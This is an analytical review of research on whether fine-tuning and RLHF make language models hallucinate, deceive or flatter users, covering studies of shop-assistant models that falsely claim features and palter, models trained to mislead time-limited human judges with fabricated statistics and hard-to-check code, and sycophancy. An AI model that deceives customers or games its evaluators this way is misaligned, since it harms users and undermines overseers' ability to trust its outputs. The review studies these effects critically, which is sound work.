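This is a closed-domain test. The prompt contained the correct information, so a gap in the model's knowledge cannot explain the false claims about missing features. Averaged over the three versions, the share of correct reports fell from 71% to 44%.

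That average depends on the mix of cases, however. If nine products in ten had the requested feature, the model would be right 85% of the time before RLHF and 91% after. The model after RLHF, which nearly always says yes, is the more accurate one whenever more than roughly 78% of products have the feature. A study of the same two models could therefore report that RLHF improved accuracy if enough of its questions were about products that have the requested feature.

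Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the facts were unknown (blank entries) than when they were negative (absent features). This is true of the odds, which their statistical test compares, and of the change in percentage points, which was 64 for blank entries and 56 for absent features. But the rate of false claims rose proportionally more for absent features, nearly sixfold compared with about fourfold for blank entries.

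The more original part of their work asks whether the model "knew" that its claims were false. They put the same question to the model as a multiple-choice item and took the probability of its first token as its internal belief, p. They recorded its claim to the customer as y, equal to 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. If the model asserts what it believes and denies what it disbelieves, r is near 1 and the index near 0. A consistent liar would have r near −1 and also an index near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If the claims bear no relation to the beliefs, the index is 1. After RLHF the index was higher by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

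Liang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not become confused about the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. The data fit that reading, with two reservations. The "belief" is itself an output of the model, produced under a different prompt, and may not reflect what drives the model when it talks to a customer. The index also rises when a model simply says yes more often. For a yes/no claim, the correlation equals

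r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of belief and q is the share of claims that are "true". Suppose the two averages are one standard deviation apart. With q at 0.5 the index is 0.5, and with q at 0.9 it is 0.7, although the gap in belief between the two kinds of claim has not changed. Saying yes almost regardless of belief is a fair example of what Frankfurt had in mind, but the index does not show whether the model was drawing finer distinctions underneath.

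The rise was much smaller away from the shop. The share of answers containing unverified claims, meaning confident assertions without support, rose by 55.6 points in the shop scenarios. On a wider benchmark of 2,400 scenarios for AI assistants it rose by 9.4, and on political questions by 4.2. It would be wrong to quote the shop figures as the effect of RLHF in general, since training there rewarded satisfied customers in a setting where a false yes pleases them. (A language model also did this labelling. It matched the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but the humans agreed with one another only slightly.)

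Liang and colleagues also counted "paltering", a literally true statement that misleads, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It rose by 57.8 points in the shop. They estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their choices. After RLHF, the reduction from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the reduction from unverified claims stayed about the same. Hallucination benchmarks would miss this part of the change, because a checker in the style of FActScore would mark every statement in such an answer as supported.

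### Checkpoints of openly documented models

Two papers from 2026 repeated such comparisons on models whose developers had published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each training stage. They came to opposite conclusions. *Stick to What You Know* tested OLMo 3 7B, and *The Alignment Paradox* tested Tülu 3 8B. Both models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

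OLMo 3 became more factual in the later stages of training. The DPO checkpoint produced more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint and also refused more often. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported, and with it the FActScore. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues' finding that the preference stage can improve truthfulness, but it is based on individual claims in long answers instead of a classifier's overall verdict. Because FActScore ignores refusals, part of such a gain can come from declining hard prompts. *Stick to What You Know* also reports that supervised training alone, on examples matched to what the model already knew, gave a higher share of supported claims than any of the OLMo checkpoints, so preference training was not evidently the best way to make a model more factual.

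*The Alignment Paradox* reports that Tülu 3's confident hallucinations increased at each step from SFT to DPO to RLVR, as the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated on a few options. Li and colleagues had seen a similar narrowing in much older models. The text that Llama-7B generated became more predictable after SFT, and again after PPO or DPO.

A count of confident errors depends on both how often a model is wrong and how sure it is. A model could, for example, give 40 wrong answers before training, 10 of them above the confidence threshold, and 30 afterwards, 20 of them above it. It would then make fewer errors overall but twice as many confident ones. The OLMo and Tülu results could therefore both be true, even of the same model. They do conflict with the broader claim in *The Alignment Paradox* that confident hallucination is intrinsic to optimising a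 reward without constraints, if that means factual reliability must get worse.

In the Tülu results, the increase continued during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the answers in that stage, so labellers' preference for confident prose cannot be the direct cause of the further increase.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) gives the most direct recent support for the view that preference training increases hallucination. It applied standard DPO to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that they often hallucinated more afterward. The hallucination rate rose by between a quarter and a half in three of the models: from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma-2-9B and from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma-2-2B. The paper attributes this to preferences that reward fluent,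 confident answers whether or not they are correct. Adding a factuality term to the training lowered the rates, which makes that explanation more plausible.

The newer studies confirm that ordinary preference training can raise error rates in models more recent than Pythia and Llama-7B, and that it can also lower them, so both older findings stand. The evidence no longer supports the idea that general-purpose preference data reliably push factuality in one direction.

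### Why the results differ in sign

The choice of feedback alone can reverse the result. Ivison and colleagues' experiments show this most clearly, because they changed the preferences but kept the same starting model and test. DPO on 60,908 pairs from StackExchange, where preferences come from readers' votes, slightly lowered the SFT model's TruthfulQA score. DPO on the same number of pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each answer on several separate qualities, raised it by nearly 13 points. In the simulated shop, the feedback pushed the model further away from accuracy by favouring assurances that the customer could not check.

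Measures also treat abstention differently, so the same change in a model's behaviour can produce different results. Suppose a model declines 30 questions out of 100, and training turns those refusals into 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Ivison and colleagues' version of TruthfulQA would record a gain of 10 points, because it counts answers that are both truthful and informative. Zhou and colleagues would record 20 more wrong answers. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU would probably show no change, since they push a model to pick an option both before and after training.

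The results also depend on the baseline. A comparison with the base model includes the effect of SFT, which lowered the score in Li and colleagues' pipeline and raised it greatly in Tülu 2. Comparisons with the SFT model show small losses in some cases, moderate gains in others, and a steady rise in confident errors.

Apart from Zhou and colleagues' survey of existing models, none of these studies compares a model with more than 14 billion parameters before and after preference training, so it is unclear whether their findings apply to the largest commercial chatbots.

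| Study | Models and preference data | Baseline | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B to 6.9B, Llama-7B; HH | Base model | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Accuracy down 25% (relative), mostly at SFT | No printed accuracy for each stage |
| Zhou and colleagues | Models of many sizes; data differ by model | Smaller or less trained models | Right, wrong or avoided | Plausible wrong answers replaced avoidance | Size and training change together |
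| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B; 14 datasets | SFT model | MMLU; written TruthfulQA | With DPO, MMLU flat; TruthfulQA up on 12 of 14 datasets | Automatic judges of truth |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b; user satisfaction | Same model before RLHF | Claims about a product's features | False claims up from 12% to 68% when the feature was absent | Setting rewards false assurances; much smaller effects elsewhere |
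| *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* | Seven models, 1B to 14B; standard DPO | What the paper calls the base model | Hallucination rate | Often up, by 2 to 6 points in the cases cited | Effect varies by model |
| *Stick to What You Know* | OLMo 3 7B; its developers' data | SFT checkpoint | Supported claims, FActScore | More supported claims and refusals after DPO; larger supported share after RLVR | FActScore leaves out refusals |
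| *The Alignment Paradox* | Tülu 3 8B; its developers' data | SFT checkpoint | Confident hallucinations | Up after DPO and again after RLVR | Combines error rate with confidence |

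## How supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

In Li and colleagues' pipeline, most of the fall in truthfulness came during SFT, before any preference training. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, had already given a reason to expect this in a public lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He argued that a model can learn to make things up by imitating correct answers, and that reinforcement learning could help correct the habit.

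### A correct answer that the model does not know

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as teaching the model a function for turning those facts into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the pretraining text contained that fact, the model learns to answer a question using what it already has, but learns nothing new about films.

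Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and a labeller correctly answers "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has nothing to retrieve, but training still pushes it to reply with a title. It learns a habit of giving plausible titles, which carries over to other questions whether or not it has a title to retrieve.

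The labeller has made no mistake here. The example is good training if the model already knows the film, but otherwise it can teach the model to guess, and the labeller cannot tell which is the case.

Goldberg (2023) gives a longer version of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He notes that a model fine-tuned on a question it can't answer may simply memorise that question and its answer. This is harmless but of little use, since developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions. If training on such questions does carry over, the model has learned to invent answers.

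Imitation can also teach a model to withhold what it knows, if the example answer is "I don't know" and the model does know. Goldberg warns that a model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers may learn to make up an answer when only ChatGPT knew the fact, and to abstain when it knows a fact that ChatGPT lacked. Schulman likewise predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more.

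Leo Gao had described the same mismatch in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. In his version, the person giving the demonstration has some information h that the model lacks. The model's best imitation of the person's words x is then

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

with the sum running over every value that h could take. This is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's own expectations and then writing as if it had observed that value. For example, a model might put the chance that a physicist was born in Vienna at 30% and in Prague at 20%. If labellers always looked up the city and stated it flatly, the best imitation names Vienna 30% of the time and Prague 20% of the time, just as flatly. The model would not hedge, because the labellers had no reason to.

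### What reinforcement learning could add

Schulman thought models can often estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. He therefore wanted the fine-tuning data to include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. Imitating these answers teaches the model the right phrases but not when to use them, which depends on what the model knows.

Reinforcement learning can teach that boundary because the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Invented titles will mostly be wrong and score badly, while remembered ones will mostly score well, so nobody has to find out in advance which films the model has learned. Goldberg adds that some supervised training must still come first, because a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. He also warns that the model may learn to abstain too often.

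One of Schulman's two reservations about the method as OpenAI then practised it was that the reward model learned from rankings, which show that one answer is better than another but not by how much. Suppose labellers always rank "Solo" above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong title. A reward model could score these answers 2, 0 and −3, or 2, −1 and −3. Both sets of scores give the same loss, because the gaps between pairs of answers are 2, 3 and 5 either way. But if "I don't know" scores 0, a guess has a higher expected score only when its chance of being right is above 60%. If "I don't know" scores −1, the chance only has to be above 40%.

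His other reservation was that labellers may lack the information to check a claim, in which case RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers make both problems worse because they usually mix true and false statements, and 100 lines of code may contain a single error.

Gao also hoped that reward would improve calibration, but he doubted that the usual KL penalty, which applies to all changes alike, would let the model change enough for that to happen.

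### Two early objections

Readers of Goldberg's post soon pointed to the InstructGPT chart, where the SFT model hallucinated least. But that chart is a poor test of Schulman's argument because it covers only closed-domain tasks, and Goldberg restricts the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. In a closed-domain task such as summarisation, the labeller and the model are given the same text, so the labeller has much less opportunity to use facts that the model lacks.

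Other readers doubted the mechanism. They argued that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, it should add the Han Solo film to the model's knowledge, much as pretraining would, so the model would learn a fact rather than a bad habit. Testing this requires finding out which facts a model had learned before fine-tuning, then varying the number of new facts in the fine-tuning data.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

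Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and updated all its weights. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and took forms such as "Where was [E] born?", with a name in place of [E].

To test which facts the model could already recall, they gave it each question with ten sets of four worked examples. With each set, they collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. The label was fairly reliable, since even after fine-tuning no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

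They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts from set to set. The test questions were about other people and places, so memorising the training answers could not help.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen. The drop was larger when more of the training facts were unknown.

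The relationship was close to linear. Each extra tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts went with a loss of about 0.8 points of test accuracy, and each tenth of learned known facts with a gain of about 0.7. The most extreme case was a model that saw only unknown facts:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, at the peak | After 50 passes | Questions the base model reliably got right, at the peak | After 50 passes |
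|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known, but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

So full fine-tuning can add facts, as the readers of Goldberg's post expected, but it can also make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by up to 14 points on the kinds of question used in training and by up to 6 points on other kinds. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

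This differs somewhat from Schulman's concern, which was that a model would answer when it does not know. In most of these runs the model answered every question, so its errors on unknown facts could hardly increase. Instead, it made more errors on facts it had known. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to produce answers without drawing on its knowledge, but they acknowledge that it may have forgotten some facts, and their main tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

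In a separate test closer to Schulman's concern, half the training facts were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Peak accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy no longer fell with further training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The model had therefore also stopped answering some questions it would otherwise have got right.

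How often this happens in practice depends on how long developers train. Stopping at the peak avoided most of the harm, but the SFT model in the InstructGPT chart was trained for 16 passes over its data. The experiment also tested only one model, with one-line answers, so a chatbot that learns from varied, longer demonstrations may not lose the same number of points.

### What a model falls back on

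Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit itself. They proposed that a model learns one general response to questions it cannot answer, a "blind guess" that keeps its total loss on such training examples as low as possible:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum is over the unfamiliar training examples. L is the training loss, P is a single distribution of answers used for all of these examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. In SFT, the best blind guess is the mixture of answers that the labellers gave to unfamiliar questions.

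They checked this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one run, the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C, equally often, while familiar questions used all four letters. When tested on new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When all four letters were equally common for both familiar and unfamiliar training questions, the predictions moved towards an even split among all four.

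For open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, they compared three sets of training answers. When the training data gave a correct answer to every question, as in the Han Solo case, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the training data answered the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were placed at random, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A labeller who adds "I don't know" answers without knowing which questions are unfamiliar to the model is doing much the same thing as placing them at random.

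Kang and colleagues then trained models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it abstained. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. This supports Schulman's view that reinforcement learning can teach a model the limits of its knowledge, but only if abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. Otherwise, reinforcement learning teaches the model to guess, as SFT does.

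They also compared the stages directly, on biographies and on plots of books and films. They continued training an SFT model with PPO, using a reward model that had learned to give 2 points for each true fact and take away 3 for each false one:

| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO; reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
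| SFT, then PPO; reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog called Sam and his young owner Jimmy. After PPO with the better reward model, it described the show as a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

The gap between the two reward models comes from the mismatch Schulman described, this time between a reward model and its training data. GPT-3.5's answers contained true claims that the reward model trained on them, which was built on Llama 2, could not recognise as true. Learning to score these claims highly taught it to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. Even so, PPO improved on SFT with either reward model. But the labels came from an automatic fact-checker rather than ordinary human preferences, so the result shows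 only what feedback can do when it is based on whether claims are true.

### Later evidence

In *Stick to What You Know*, knowledge-matched supervised training worked in a newer model, which supports the mismatch argument. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team applied this idea by aligning its instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. They also cite FLAME, where fine-tuning on answers written with retrieved documents made a model less factual.

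Why new facts do harm is less settled. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge during training. It also describes Sun and colleagues' (2025) finding that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model taught the title *Solo* might then give it for other films. Such leakage of a particular fact, rather than a general habit of guessing, could explain part of the accuracy loss that Gekhman and colleagues measured. It could not easily explain why Kang and colleagues' model fell back on B and C, since that pattern followed the mix of training answers and not any single fact.

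Other researchers look for the cause outside SFT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others, Vempala argues that pretraining already encourages hallucination and that later training sustains it by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. Kang and colleagues saw this effect of later training when abstaining lost the model 3 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning for complex reasoning has increased hallucination, which weakens the case that reinforcement learning by itself would be the remedy. The solution they propose is reinforcement learning that rewards factual answers.

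SFT does not always make a model less truthful, either, as Tülu 2's gain on TruthfulQA showed. But the correct answers to that benchmark's questions may well have been in the base model's pretraining data, so examples of how to answer could help more than the mismatch hurts.

### Which stage to blame

Suppose a base model gives only 30 false answers to 100 questions about obscure people, mostly because it often fails to answer. It gives 70 after SFT and 50 after preference training. Anyone who compares the base model with the finished assistant will find 20 more false answers and may blame RLHF, even though preference training reduced the number by 20. The comparison would give the same result if SFT had left the number at 30 and preference training had added 20.

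Testing the SFT model as well would separate those two cases, but the effects of the stages would still not be independent. PPO can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes, so SFT that stops the model from ever writing "I don't know" also limits what later feedback can correct. Hallucination may also increase during preference training for the same reason that Schulman gave for imitation. DPO raises the probability of stored answers, which another model may have written using facts that the model in training lacks. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to DPO for this reason, although they did not test this.

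## How labellers judge answers they cannot check

Preference training makes a fabricated answer more likely if labellers tend to choose it over the alternatives. They may choose it because they don't notice that it is false, or because they like something else about it, such as its confident tone. These two causes affect training differently, though writers on RLHF often treat them as one fault.

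### Time, sources and length

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. If four answers were biographies as long as Vicuna 7B's, with about 46 facts each, checking all of the roughly 184 facts at a minute each would take about three hours.

Pay rates give a rough idea of how long people spend on each judgement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid participants recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, 30p to score the overall quality of two answers. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. Other participants received 60p to check a pair for errors, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for at least seven types of error in two answers. Their instructions asked them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the task did not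 require them to name a source. The people scoring overall quality were not asked to look facts up and could use whatever criteria they thought important.

On the website Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and say which is better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each judgement.

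### When a false answer wins

Suppose a labeller compares a true answer with a false one. With probability d they notice the error, and then they always choose the true answer. If they miss it, they choose the false answer with probability c. The false answer therefore wins with probability

(1 − d) × c

If the two answers are equally appealing (c = 0.5), labellers choose the false one at most half the time, however bad they are at spotting errors. If they spot 20% of errors (d = 0.2), they choose it 40% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would still score true answers higher, though by less than if labellers caught every error.

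Missed errors alone only weaken the penalty for fabrication. Training rewards fabrication only if labellers also find the false answer more appealing for some other reason. If they catch the error 20% of the time (d = 0.2), they must prefer the false answer more than 62.5% of the time when they miss it (c > 0.625).

Labellers' preference for confidence also affects training when both answers are true. If only one of them says "probably", a labeller who dislikes hedging picks the other. The model then learns to hedge less, whether or not it has good grounds for certainty.

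### Assertive wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues first tested how much errors lower an answer's score. One group of participants looked for ten types of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by language models and some by people. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the errors and drops weak predictors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

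Participants therefore penalised falsehood to some extent without being told to. However, the regression used only the errors that participants had marked, so it can't show how texts scored when everyone missed the error.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how many errors people missed. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Participants marked errors in 1,500 new texts, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals. An "inconsistency" means that the text misrepresents or changes information from the request.

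| Style of answer | Factual errors, participants | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, participants | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Participants found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Dividing the participants' rate by the researchers' gives rough estimates of d of 57% for cautious texts, 21% for texts with no style instruction and 9% for assertive ones. These estimates are probably too high, because participants may have marked errors in some correct texts. If d were 57%, a false answer could win at most 43% of its comparisons with a true one, but if d were 9%, it would win more than half of them once c passed 0.55.

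A reader can find the inconsistencies by comparing the answer with the request, without looking anything up, but participants still missed most of those in the assertive texts. A lack of sources therefore can't fully explain the missed errors. Assertive wording may also make people read less closely.

The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased their own checks. The subset was also small, with about 60 texts per style before they removed refusals, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 texts. The checks are therefore weak evidence that assertive texts contained more factual errors, but better evidence that participants overlooked most of the errors. Hosking and colleagues also observed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

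Participants' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues included an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no less true, yet participants marked more factual errors in them, apparently because they had already decided the answers were bad.

Texts that participants rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Participants may prefer assertiveness, but good answers may also sound more assertive, or errors in assertive texts may go unnoticed and so not lower their scores. A different kind of evidence is needed to distinguish a preference for assertiveness from a failure to notice errors.

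### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a taste in four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. (This is not the Zhou who led the *Nature* study.) The datasets include Anthropic's HH, two sets of comparisons from OpenAI and one synthetic set. The researchers counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the answers that labellers chose and in those they rejected:

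| Wording | In chosen answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedging and wording that stressed certainty were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, labellers chose plain answers, which had neither, 9% more often than answers that stressed certainty. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those that stressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

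A plain answer sounds confident to readers, though. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on about 90% of replies that began by stressing certainty, about 90% of plain ones and about 10% of hedged ones. A preference for plain statements can therefore make a model sound surer than it should, even if labellers never reward phrases like "I'm certain".

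The bias against hedged answers is small, and it may partly reflect good judgement, because hedged answers may be worse on average. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without checking which answers were true. In a separate test, they asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and found that 53% of answers expressing certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those expressing uncertainty. A labeller who knew nothing about the subject would have been right more often by choosing the confident answer. Those models did not write the answers in the preference data, but the same pattern could exist there.

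A 9% advantage for plain answers corresponds to a value of c between 0.52 and 0.55. Combined with Hosking and colleagues' 9% detection rate for assertive texts, this means a confident false answer would win 47% to 50% of its comparisons with a true but hedged one. The estimate is crude because it combines two studies of different texts. Still, it suggests that the comparison can be close enough for a modest change in the task or the labellers to reverse the training signal. That would fit the mixed results from different preference datasets.

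### Answers that people find convincing

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, directly examined how people and preference models (another name for reward models) choose between correct answers and sycophantic ones, which agree with the user's view even when it is mistaken. Both chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones in a "non-negligible fraction" of cases.

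Wen and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiment with human judges, the prompt explicitly told the language model to deceive people. The result therefore shows that people can believe a well-written falsehood, but not how often a model would produce one after ordinary training. To test this, they measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Participants saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 participants were native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They earned $3 for a correct judgement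 and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

Both models went through SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences and a specific one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

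Participants judged answers to 250 questions per dataset from the models before and after PPO. True correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, but people's judgements did:

| Setting | Rise in answers judged correct, in points | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
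| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the specific reward, participants' judgements were less accurate than chance, partly because the scoring counted "I'm not sure" as disagreeing with the model.

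Carelessness doesn't explain the change either. On the reading task, participants used the full three minutes for the model's answers both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540). Because they were judging correctness and were paid more for being right, the experiment tested their ability to detect errors more than their taste.

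After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with better-looking evidence. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The participant agreed, citing the statistics. The SFT model also fabricated evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and participants found it less convincing. The study did not count fabrications before and after RLHF, so it shows that they became more convincing but not whether they became more frequent.

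In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so students had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem. The SFT model's program for the same problem also failed some of the benchmark's tests, passing 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, and labellers' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

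### The dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code for these experiments. They found that in the reading task, the reward models scored the answer and the argument without the passage containing the evidence, so the models could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

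The model in training had almost as little information, because the code cut each passage after a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that the shortened text was insufficient to answer the question 86% to 89% of the time. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. A model given so little text can raise its reward by arguing more persuasively, but not by reading more carefully.

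Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the general reward model and the model in training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. But they had also replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the missing text. When they kept these changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain, though the new model or prompt was enough to remove the original decline.

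Chandna and colleagues' critique covers only part of the study, because they reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements. In the programming task, they found that the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

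In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic. They wrote that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had deliberately left the passage out of the specific reward model's input because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document.

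The reply makes a fair point about labellers who never open the source. But a person with three minutes can at least search a passage for a name or a quotation, whereas these reward models had none of the text. The paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the cuts. The figures for the reading task are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is less affected, but its training used an imitation of human feedback.

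### Whether labellers have a preference at all

A labeller who can't tell which of two answers is true still has to choose one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many such choices don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, or changed their answers when the wording of the question changed.

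Their paper distinguishes choices that reflect no opinion from those that reflect an opinion formed on the spot, a stable preference or a fault in the questionnaire. For example, one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was not just random noise. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

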